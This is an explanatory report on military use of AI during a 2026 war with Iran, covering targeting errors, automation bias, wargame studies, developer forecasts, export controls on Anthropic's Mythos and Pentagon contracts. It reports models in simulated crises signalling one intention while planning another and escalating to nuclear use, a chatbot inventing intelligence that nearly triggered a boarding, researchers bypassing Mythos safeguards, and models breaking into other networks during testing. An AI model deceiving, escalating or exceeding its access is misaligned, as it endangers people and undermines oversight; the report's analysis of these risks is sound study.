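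It is unknown whether Claude played a part in the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His answer is credible, but it means that the company best able to explain a mistake by Claude cannot find out whether there was one.

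The military normally assesses the effects of a notable strike in three stages. In this case, the first two took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. CNN's sources called this unprecedented. One of them said the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage, having been embarrassed a year earlier when such a review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

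A US official gave another explanation, that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Even if that is true, it does not explain why Congress could not see an unclassified version. Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth on 24 July why the school had stayed on the target list for so long and when the report would appear. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

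### A chatbot's error and a Chinese ship

The false information at Minab was in a government database, but in another case from the same war it came from a chatbot. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked the chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly reported that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

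US commanders were preparing to board a Chinese ship, with aircraft in the air and boarding teams getting ready, when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that its content had come from a chatbot and called off the operation. This account comes from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells it in detail. The sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, so the case is not evidence against any particular model.

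Human review worked here, but very late. The formatting probably contributed to the delay, because the document looked like a standard intelligence report, and readers of those assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. Marking which statements came from a model would be an easy safeguard, since reviewers would know what to check first.

### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

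Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. It leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff seem to have made the second mistake if they took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was current.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a much older experiment that measured that effect. Volunteers did a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that was shown on everyone's screen, the participants with the aid responded 59% of the time, while those without one responded to the same events 97% of the time.

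Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of images, decided whether one of them showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. They could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random. Participants reversed their answers in well over half of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

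How much people trust AI varies with their experience of it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or machine adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Since GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon has quickly introduced a very large number of people to AI, and many of them may now be at the stage where people tend to trust it too much.

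None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff with the tools they use. Military analysts have procedures, colleagues and legal duties that a volunteer lacks, and no army would buy a system whose advice was random. The studies do show that human review alone is not enough to correct a machine's errors. A reviewer also needs time, independent information and some reason to doubt the machine. The officials who described Minab mentioned problems with all three.

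### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when the models themselves make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model. Over 14 turns, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mostly of historical interest.

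In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models never chose to give way or withdraw, even when they were losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

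Payne's models had a different job from Claude's in Maven. They acted as heads of state, and nobody could overrule them. A model in a targeting system searches, summarises and ranks, and its output goes to people. The rate of nuclear use also depends on how the researcher writes the scenario and which actions it offers. A model may treat the exercise as a game, in which using nuclear weapons has no real consequences, and might not give the same advice to a real commander. Claude Gov has also had its own training, so results for an ordinary commercial Claude may not apply to it.

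A simulation can reveal tendencies worth testing in a real system. For instance, if a model rarely suggests backing down, a planner who asks it for five options may receive five forms of escalation, and would notice that de-escalation was missing only if they knew about the tendency. The harm depends on how far people defer to the model. Measuring that deference would take an experiment in which some trained officers receive the model's advice and others do not. Neither Payne's study nor Rivera's was designed to measure it.

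### Does AI reduce error or hide it?

Militaries killed civilians by mistake long before they had AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software could flag some of these assumptions. The school in Minab had a website and was active on social media, so automatically comparing the target list with public sources might well have found it. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts hope software will check targets against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever it flags.

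Speed can also save the lives of a military's own personnel, such as pilots flying towards an air-defence missile. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, when it used to take 20 or 30 minutes. A false alarm here usually leads only to a detour, so a model can be worth having even if it is often wrong. In offensive targeting, a mistake can kill people who posed no threat.

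Feldstein objects that fast systems leave operators too little time to make sure that a target is legitimate, and that a design flaw can spread through a whole campaign once software does most of the work of combining intelligence. A more accurate system can also do more harm in total if it allows enough additional strikes. In a hypothetical case where AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but allowed three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise by half.

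Much therefore depends on whether commanders use the time that AI saves to check each target or to attack more of them. On 28 February they seem to have chosen to attack more, if the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the final review. That was a decision about the pace of the war, since attacking fewer targets on the first day or using more reviewers would have allowed more checking with the same software.

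The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic believed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Cooper's assurance that humans decide means that the Iran campaign was not autonomous in this sense. But human approval provides much less protection when the person approving a target lacks the time or information to question it.

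Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that whether a human or a machine made the decision matters less. He argues that if the military does not assess the effects of operations that involve AI, it cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. By that standard the Pentagon cannot easily defend Maven's record, because it had not ordered the stage of assessment for Minab that looks at all the intelligence. Lewis adds that militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Palantir built its checking tools within months of the strike, so the main obstacle before the war was probably a lack of demand.

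## How have developers' claims about AI's impact shaped what governments want?

Since 2024, AI developers and people close to them have told governments that the technology will soon decide which countries are powerful. US officials accepted much of this. The belief gave them a reason to buy AI quickly, for fear that a rival would gain the advantage first, and to treat developers as advisers on what was coming. It also gave them an argument for control, because a government is reluctant to let a private company set the terms for using a technology that decides wars. Anthropic experienced all of these effects in the spring of 2026, when it got a meeting with senior White House officials because of its newest model, Mythos, while the Pentagon was removing its products.

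### What did the developers predict?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Based on the growth of computing power and improvements in training methods, he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected such systems to speed up AI research, and thought a lead of a few months could then become decisive in war. He concluded that no government would leave this to start-ups with weak security. He expected the state to run the leading AI project in some form by 2027 or 2028, although the companies might stay nominally private and work rather like defence contractors.

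Most of this argument depends on AI accelerating its own development so sharply that rivals have no time to respond. If progress is fast but steady, a government can protect its interests through contracts and regulation, and has less reason to take over a company.

OpenAI made a more commercial case in March 2025, when it sent the White House proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow, and asked for relief from state laws and quicker approval of AI tools in government. It also suggested that government and industry build models trained on classified data, for national security tasks that have no commercial market. OpenAI thus warned about China and made an offer to the Pentagon in the same document, which is a reason to read the warning carefully but does not make it false.

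Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the broadest claims. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about benefits such as curing diseases, but he also proposed that democracies form a coalition to stay ahead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, use its lead to gain military superiority, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

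In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He used this "country of geniuses" to describe a kind of AI that he thought could be one or two years away, but might take considerably longer.

Much of Amodei's January essay concerns what a democracy might do with such power to its own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools of oppression that worried him: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda entirely, but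 considered autonomous weapons a harder case because a democracy may need them against a foreign army. This helps explain why Anthropic gave the Pentagon different reasons for its two restrictions. A more reliable model could remove Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare, but would make mass surveillance more dangerous.

By the summer Amodei's language was stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI is likely to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". His hypothetical country of geniuses now had 100 million inhabitants, and 10 million could work on each of military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

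These figures illustrate an idea and are not estimates. The comparison works only if thinking is what limits military power. Ten million brilliant designers would still need factories, metals, fuel and test ranges to produce drones, and they would have to persuade a commander to accept their plans. Amodei could answer that they would also find ways around many of these limits. Nobody has measured how quickly they could do so, but that speed determines whether a three-year lead is overwhelming or merely useful.

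### The official language of competition

Officials can act on such forecasts without a firm date. Buying too early wastes money, but buying too late could leave them permanently behind if the forecast is right, and even a modest chance of that can justify a large programme. But the same reasoning works for almost any sufficiently frightening forecast, and it does not help officials tell useful products from useless ones.

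Three government documents show how the argument for urgency developed. President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, President Trump published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026.

| Document | Why hurry? | What limits apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, October 2024 | The United States could lose ground to strategic competitors | Agencies must pair speed with safeguards, and a companion framework forbids some uses |
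| Action Plan, July 2025 | The country is in a race for global dominance, with economic and military benefits for the winner | Fewer rules for developers, but military AI should be secure and reliable, and the government should test frontier models for security risks |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI | The law, since contracts must allow any lawful use and officials can waive most other requirements |

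Both administrations assumed that AI is a contest between states, but they differed over how cautious a state can be while competing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the heading under which Hegseth redefined responsible AI: "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Trump also took the idea of a race in a direction that Amodei rejects. On the day of the Action Plan he signed an order to promote exports of American AI, from chips to applications. One aim, according to the text reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), is to get American technology and standards adopted worldwide to "secure our continued technological dominance". On this view a country wins by having the most customers. Amodei thinks this way of competing is carried over from the internet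 and telecommunications, and that AI is more like nuclear weapons than a product to spread around the world. He wants democracies to share chips within a coalition and deny them to adversaries. Both approaches support sales to allies, but they can conflict when a country that is neither an ally nor an adversary wants to buy.

The evidence that developers' essays shaped these documents is mostly timing. *Machines of Loving Grace* can hardly have shaped the October 2024 memorandum, which Biden had ordered a year in advance and which appeared less than two weeks after the essay. Officials had also believed in an AI race for years. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, a commission created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete. Industry had a voice in that commission, and OpenAI had one in the consultation on the Action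 Plan. This shows that industry had access to the policy process, but many others were making similar arguments, and the published texts do not show whose arguments officials found convincing.

### Who tells the government what is coming?

The people who know most about the next generation of models work for the companies that will sell them, which is a practical problem for officials who believe developers' forecasts. The Pentagon's solution was to get advice through its contracts, some of which require developers to help it forecast risks.

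The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, presents reporting by The Intercept on these terms. The purpose given in the contracts is "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments, especially where lives are at stake.

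Khlaaf's objection is strong. A developer that wants a larger contract has a reason to exaggerate what its next model will do, and one that fears regulation has a reason to play down the danger. Independent assessors would reduce both temptations, but they would still need the developer to give them access to unreleased models. The government could use developers for early warnings and have someone else check those warnings before it acts.

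The US government has had a form of voluntary model testing for several years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit. According to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part when the department announced in May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to join. The details of that announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

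### Mythos, from forecast to demonstration

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would give selected organisations access to the Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The model is very good at finding "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about, and at writing code that exploits them. Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in.

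Exploit code is better evidence than an essay because an engineer can run it and see whether it works, whereas nobody can check today whether AI will dominate warfare in 2028. Amodei treats Mythos as proof "beyond doubt" that AI models have become strategically important tools. That seems right for cybersecurity, since banks, power companies and armed forces all depend on software with undiscovered flaws. Mythos is much weaker evidence about drone production or military strategy, where there is no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

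The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it. The court found that Anthropic then gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss collaboration, and Anthropic described the talks as productive. According to press reports in the court file from about the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it.

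The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had ordered its components on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A phase-out allows existing uses to continue for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with deploying a new model from the same company. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

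The government's position probably reflected different officials wanting different things. Even Hegseth, who objected to Anthropic's terms, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to the company's representatives in February, at the meeting where he threatened to exclude the company or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. An agency could reasonably use a supplier's models to find software flaws but not to plan operations, because engineers can confirm a flaw that Mythos reports without trusting Anthropic, while a subtle distortion in a plan might go unnoticed. But the Pentagon's order covered all its systems and made no such distinction, so this was probably not the reasoning at the time.

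Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief on 20 October supporting Anthropic and asking the appeals court to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon. They cite the department's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos as an example of what the country loses by excluding the company, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

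### The executive order of June 2026

Mythos also changed what the White House wanted from developers. Trump had promised to leave the industry alone, but by May his officials were preparing an order under which the government would test powerful models before their release. He invited AI executives to a signing on 21 May but cancelled it that day. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly campaigned against the draft overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The complaint was that only "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, wanted it. Trump said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

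This is the closest thing to direct evidence that people in the industry changed a presidential decision, although it too rests on press reports. Musk and Zuckerberg, who also run companies that develop AI, wanted the opposite of what Amodei wanted. Both sides could cite the race with China, one as a reason to examine dangerous models before adversaries could exploit them and the other as a reason not to slow down.

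Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has several steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director controls the designation, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains.
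3. A developer may agree to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early.

The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Earlier drafts of the order had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the shorter final period a compromise between the officials most worried about security and those most opposed to regulation. The order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, so officials have considerable influence over who gets the best tools first.

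A senior official, speaking to reporters in May about the order's development, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met the government about cybersecurity. The Treasury had also consulted banks. What the companies said in those meetings is not public, so it is hard to tell how far Anthropic's warnings led to the order. According to Mondaq, the releases of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach. That is a reasonable inference, since the order deals mainly with cyber capabilities and came two months after Mythos. It suggests that the two products influenced the White House more than years of essays had, although the essays may have prepared officials to take the products seriously.

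The developers welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right", and Reuters also quotes approving comments from Google and Anthropic. Their approval is unsurprising, because the order is voluntary, involves the developers in deciding who gets early access, and expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

### A licence requirement for one company

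Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, another new Anthropic model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

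The June order did not prevent this because it limited only what officials could do under the order itself. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two new steps in his reasoning. He treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered its weights. He also treated use over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software without a transfer of the underlying technology was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued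 to overturn the letter.

According to press reports, the immediate cause was a warning from another US company, which told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use their full hacking abilities. If so, Lutnick was responding to a specific security problem rather than to Amodei's predictions. But those predictions made strict measures easier to defend, because officials could hardly dismiss a flaw in the safeguards of a model that its own maker considered a strategic tool.

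On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer released its new models to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Two developers were therefore releasing their strongest models first to customers the government had approved or at least knew about, within a month of an order that ruled out creating a licensing system.

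Amodei had asked for a different form of government power over dangerous models. In the essay he published after the June order, he compared frontier AI to aircraft and proposed that qualified outsiders test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He wanted to limit this power to those risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's letter went to a single company and applied no published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could still set technical thresholds for every developer's models, which would be closer to what Amodei described.

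### How opponents used Anthropic's warnings

Amodei's January essay takes up 88 pages of the official record that the government filed to justify excluding Anthropic. He argued in it for limits on governments as well as companies, but the Pentagon's supporters could use the same view of AI to argue that no company should set such limits.

Supporters of government control start from developers' own comparison of advanced AI to the most powerful weapons in history. In a democracy, they argue, elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use weapons in war, so a company that forbids some lawful uses takes part in those decisions without having been elected. The more powerful the company's technology is, the less acceptable they find this. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, from the America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to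 Trump, holds that once a company becomes deeply involved in national security operations, the government may treat its claim to a veto as a supply chain concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not expect to be built into military systems on its own terms.

By November, Anthropic's warnings about AI were being used against it in court. When the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The government also opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance.

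The argument from danger is serious, and Amodei accepts part of it. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the argument does not settle how much the state should be able to do. If AI is as powerful as he believes, it could help a government watch its citizens or put down protests with weapons that never refuse an order, which also gives more reason to restrain the government. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

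The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress and the courts should impose those restraints, not a supplier. In his later essay Amodei largely agrees. He asks for laws to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk and analysing it. The two sides still disagree about the period before Congress acts. Anthropic thinks a supplier should impose the restraints through its contracts in the meantime, while the Pentagon thinks it may do whatever the law allows until the law changes. The fear that a rival will get ahead makes this harder to resolve, since it is a reason both to write the rules soon and to avoid anything that might slow the military down.

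Anthropic's descriptions of its safety work also caused it trouble. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from doing certain tasks. Most customers would see those restrictions as a safety feature.

Two courts disagree on whether Anthropic's public warnings led the Pentagon to exclude it. Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism. The appeals court saw no causal link, partly because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. National Law Review reports that the court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept an "any lawful use" clause.

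### Are the claims salesmanship?

The EFF, a digital rights group, supports Anthropic in court but thinks the company fed public anxiety about its Mythos model by at first calling it too dangerous for general release and limiting it to a few partners. The group considers finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model. It wants regulators to look past the hype, and points out that the government put export controls on Anthropic's models while leaving others with similar abilities under a voluntary scheme. Cybersecurity experts and executives have also complained in an open letter that the controls keep the best tools from people who repair software.

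Critics of this kind can point to an obvious motive. A developer that persuades a government that AI will decide wars is also advertising its product, and the limited release of a supposedly dangerous model is good publicity. Amodei himself has written about the pull of money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his January essay, in which he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all.

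Amodei rejects the idea that talk of AI's risks is marketing. He thinks people worry because the risks are real, and that developers have a duty to be open about them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator thezvi found Amodei's January essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that he adjusts his message to his customers. The warnings also hurt Anthropic when the government made it restrict its newest models. That is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because the company did not know in advance how much they would hurt it.

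A speaker's motives are a poor guide to whether a forecast is true, and the record since 2024 is a better one. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about four hours. In a later essay he wrote that models now write most of the code at major AI companies, when four years earlier they could barely produce a coherent line. Sceptics who expected progress to stall after 2024 were wrong. The EFF's own argument also supports part of the forecast. If other developers are quickly catching up with Mythos, there is less reason to single out Anthropic, but dangerous hacking ability is also becoming common, as Amodei predicted.

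The military claims have been tested much less. Faster targeting did not decide the war with Iran, which shows that a large advantage in current AI does not guarantee victory. But the war does not refute Amodei's prediction, which concerns much stronger AI than the models of early 2026.

What governments should want also depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Amodei's picture of Marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year lead. If competitors can match a model like Mythos within months, buying early gives an army only a short advantage that it must renew with every generation of models. The army would then gain more from being able to test and replace models quickly than from owning the best one at any moment.

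## What do the contracts commit developers and the military to?

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The heavily redacted papers include the original agreements and later amendments. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has put them online.

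Under the agreements, the companies advise the military as well as supplying it, and the military shares some of its problems and plans with them. The sums committed at first were small. One amendment has caused a dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to supply models that hardly ever refuse a request.

The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so it is not a neutral source on the company. But its reporting often quotes the papers, and anyone can check the quotations against the published copies.

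### A ceiling of $200 million

The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses range from combat and intelligence to logistics. Each agreement runs for two years and is worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's began in June 2025 and the others in July.

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can spend under an agreement. The amount it has legally committed, or "obligated", can be far less. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. The contract database HigherGov lists the same initial sum, $1,999,998, for Anthropic. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) and *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduce the Pentagon's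 notices for the other two awards, which give the same figure. (AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting company, since the Pentagon announced four awards and the other three went to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.) The initial commitments therefore came to about $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

HigherGov's record of the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, shows that the commitment to OpenAI had grown by one dollar by the end of March 2026. By then the Pentagon had also added a year to the listed end date and arranged to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. The classified work may have separate funding, and the Pentagon may have committed more since March, so $2 million is probably not all that OpenAI has earned from the military. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports a larger contract, worth $3.5 million, to train Cyber Command staff.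 Such sums are hard to find, Poulson explains, because "other transaction" agreements fall outside the ordinary acquisition rules and so do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

Developers of this size signed for the chance of much larger sales rather than for $2 million. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that the project was a way to explore possible uses and could lead to a production agreement. The Pentagon could award that agreement without another competition, so a developer that took part in the trial had a good chance at those sales. The Pentagon could try four suppliers cheaply before choosing what to buy.

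### What do the developers have to do?

The contracts mainly commit developers to building prototypes and improving them with the military. All four agreements describe this as "iterative refinement" of models for real problems, in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In such work, military users typically try a prototype on a task, engineers find out where it fails, and the users then try an improved version.

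Under an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that these engineers will have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers will also be involved. OpenAI could then have staff who see how soldiers and analysts use the model, which Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. Secrecy rules would still limit what those staff could tell colleagues without clearances.

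The second group of duties concerns advice. All four developers must brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, on current and likely uses, and on how they expect the technology to develop. They must also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google must also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Some of these briefings take place in classified settings.

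Such advice is useful to an organisation that has trouble hiring AI specialists, but it also means the Pentagon asks companies how to adopt the kind of product they sell. A supplier can answer honestly and still fail to raise a question that might reduce its sales, such as whether a simpler program would do the job.

Engineers and policy experts from the four companies also have to join tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through an imagined event and decide what they would do as the situation changes. For instance, they might imagine that a model used to summarise intelligence starts to make serious mistakes during a crisis. They could then find that nobody knows who has the authority to stop using it, or how staff would do the work without it. These exercises cost little and do not require a finished product. The papers do not describe the scenarios.

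Finally, the developers must hold exercises to forecast risks and think of threats, including dangers that their own future models might create.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that the papers show much closer cooperation than people had understood. She also doubts the limits that some developers claim to have set, because companies with "red lines" on autonomous weapons had signed agreements to work on autonomous systems. Her first point is well supported, but the second depends on what the companies built. "Autonomous systems" can include supply drones and software agents as well as weapons, and a developer could work on the first two while still refusing to let its model choose whom to kill.

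### What does the Pentagon offer in return?

Besides money, the Pentagon offers information that developers could not easily get elsewhere. The agreements allow it to share four kinds:

- benchmark datasets, which are collections of test questions or tasks, for defence uses
- briefings on military missions and threats
- briefings on how a developer's technology could apply to operational problems
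- plans and strategies for adopting AI in future.

The developers get access to users mostly through joint work on prototypes and, in OpenAI's case, through engineers placed with the military. When CDAO announced the awards, it said they would help the companies understand national security needs.

The datasets are valuable because a developer cannot improve a model for a task if it cannot measure the model's performance. Public benchmarks contain plenty of mathematics and programming but few military supply problems or intercepted messages. But once a developer has a benchmark's questions, it can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or not, and a high score is then weaker evidence of how the model will handle new work. The Pentagon would need to withhold some tests to find out whether a prototype had really improved.

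Knowing the Pentagon's plans is also a commercial advantage. All four developers may receive such briefings, so none necessarily gains an advantage over the others, but they gain one over a smaller company that has to guess what the military will want to buy in two years.

### Can developers judge the risks of their own products?

The Pentagon asks developers to forecast risks because they already do this work and have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. This is sensible, since officials who wait for a model's release may have little time to prepare for, say, a sudden improvement in hacking ability.

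Besides the conflict of interest, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that developers do this well. She questions whether OpenAI and Anthropic are fit to help design safeguards, since both recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She thinks developers have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit the industry, such as an arms race or a threat to human existence. She also considers it undemocratic for companies to decide which risks count when lives are at stake.

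The break-ins are good evidence that developers did not fully control their models, but weaker evidence that independent experts would have forecast the problem better, since those experts had less access to the models. The charge of bias is more serious for the Pentagon. An official who hears mainly about an arms race will want to buy more AI, while one who hears about invented facts in intelligence reports may want to buy more slowly and check more.

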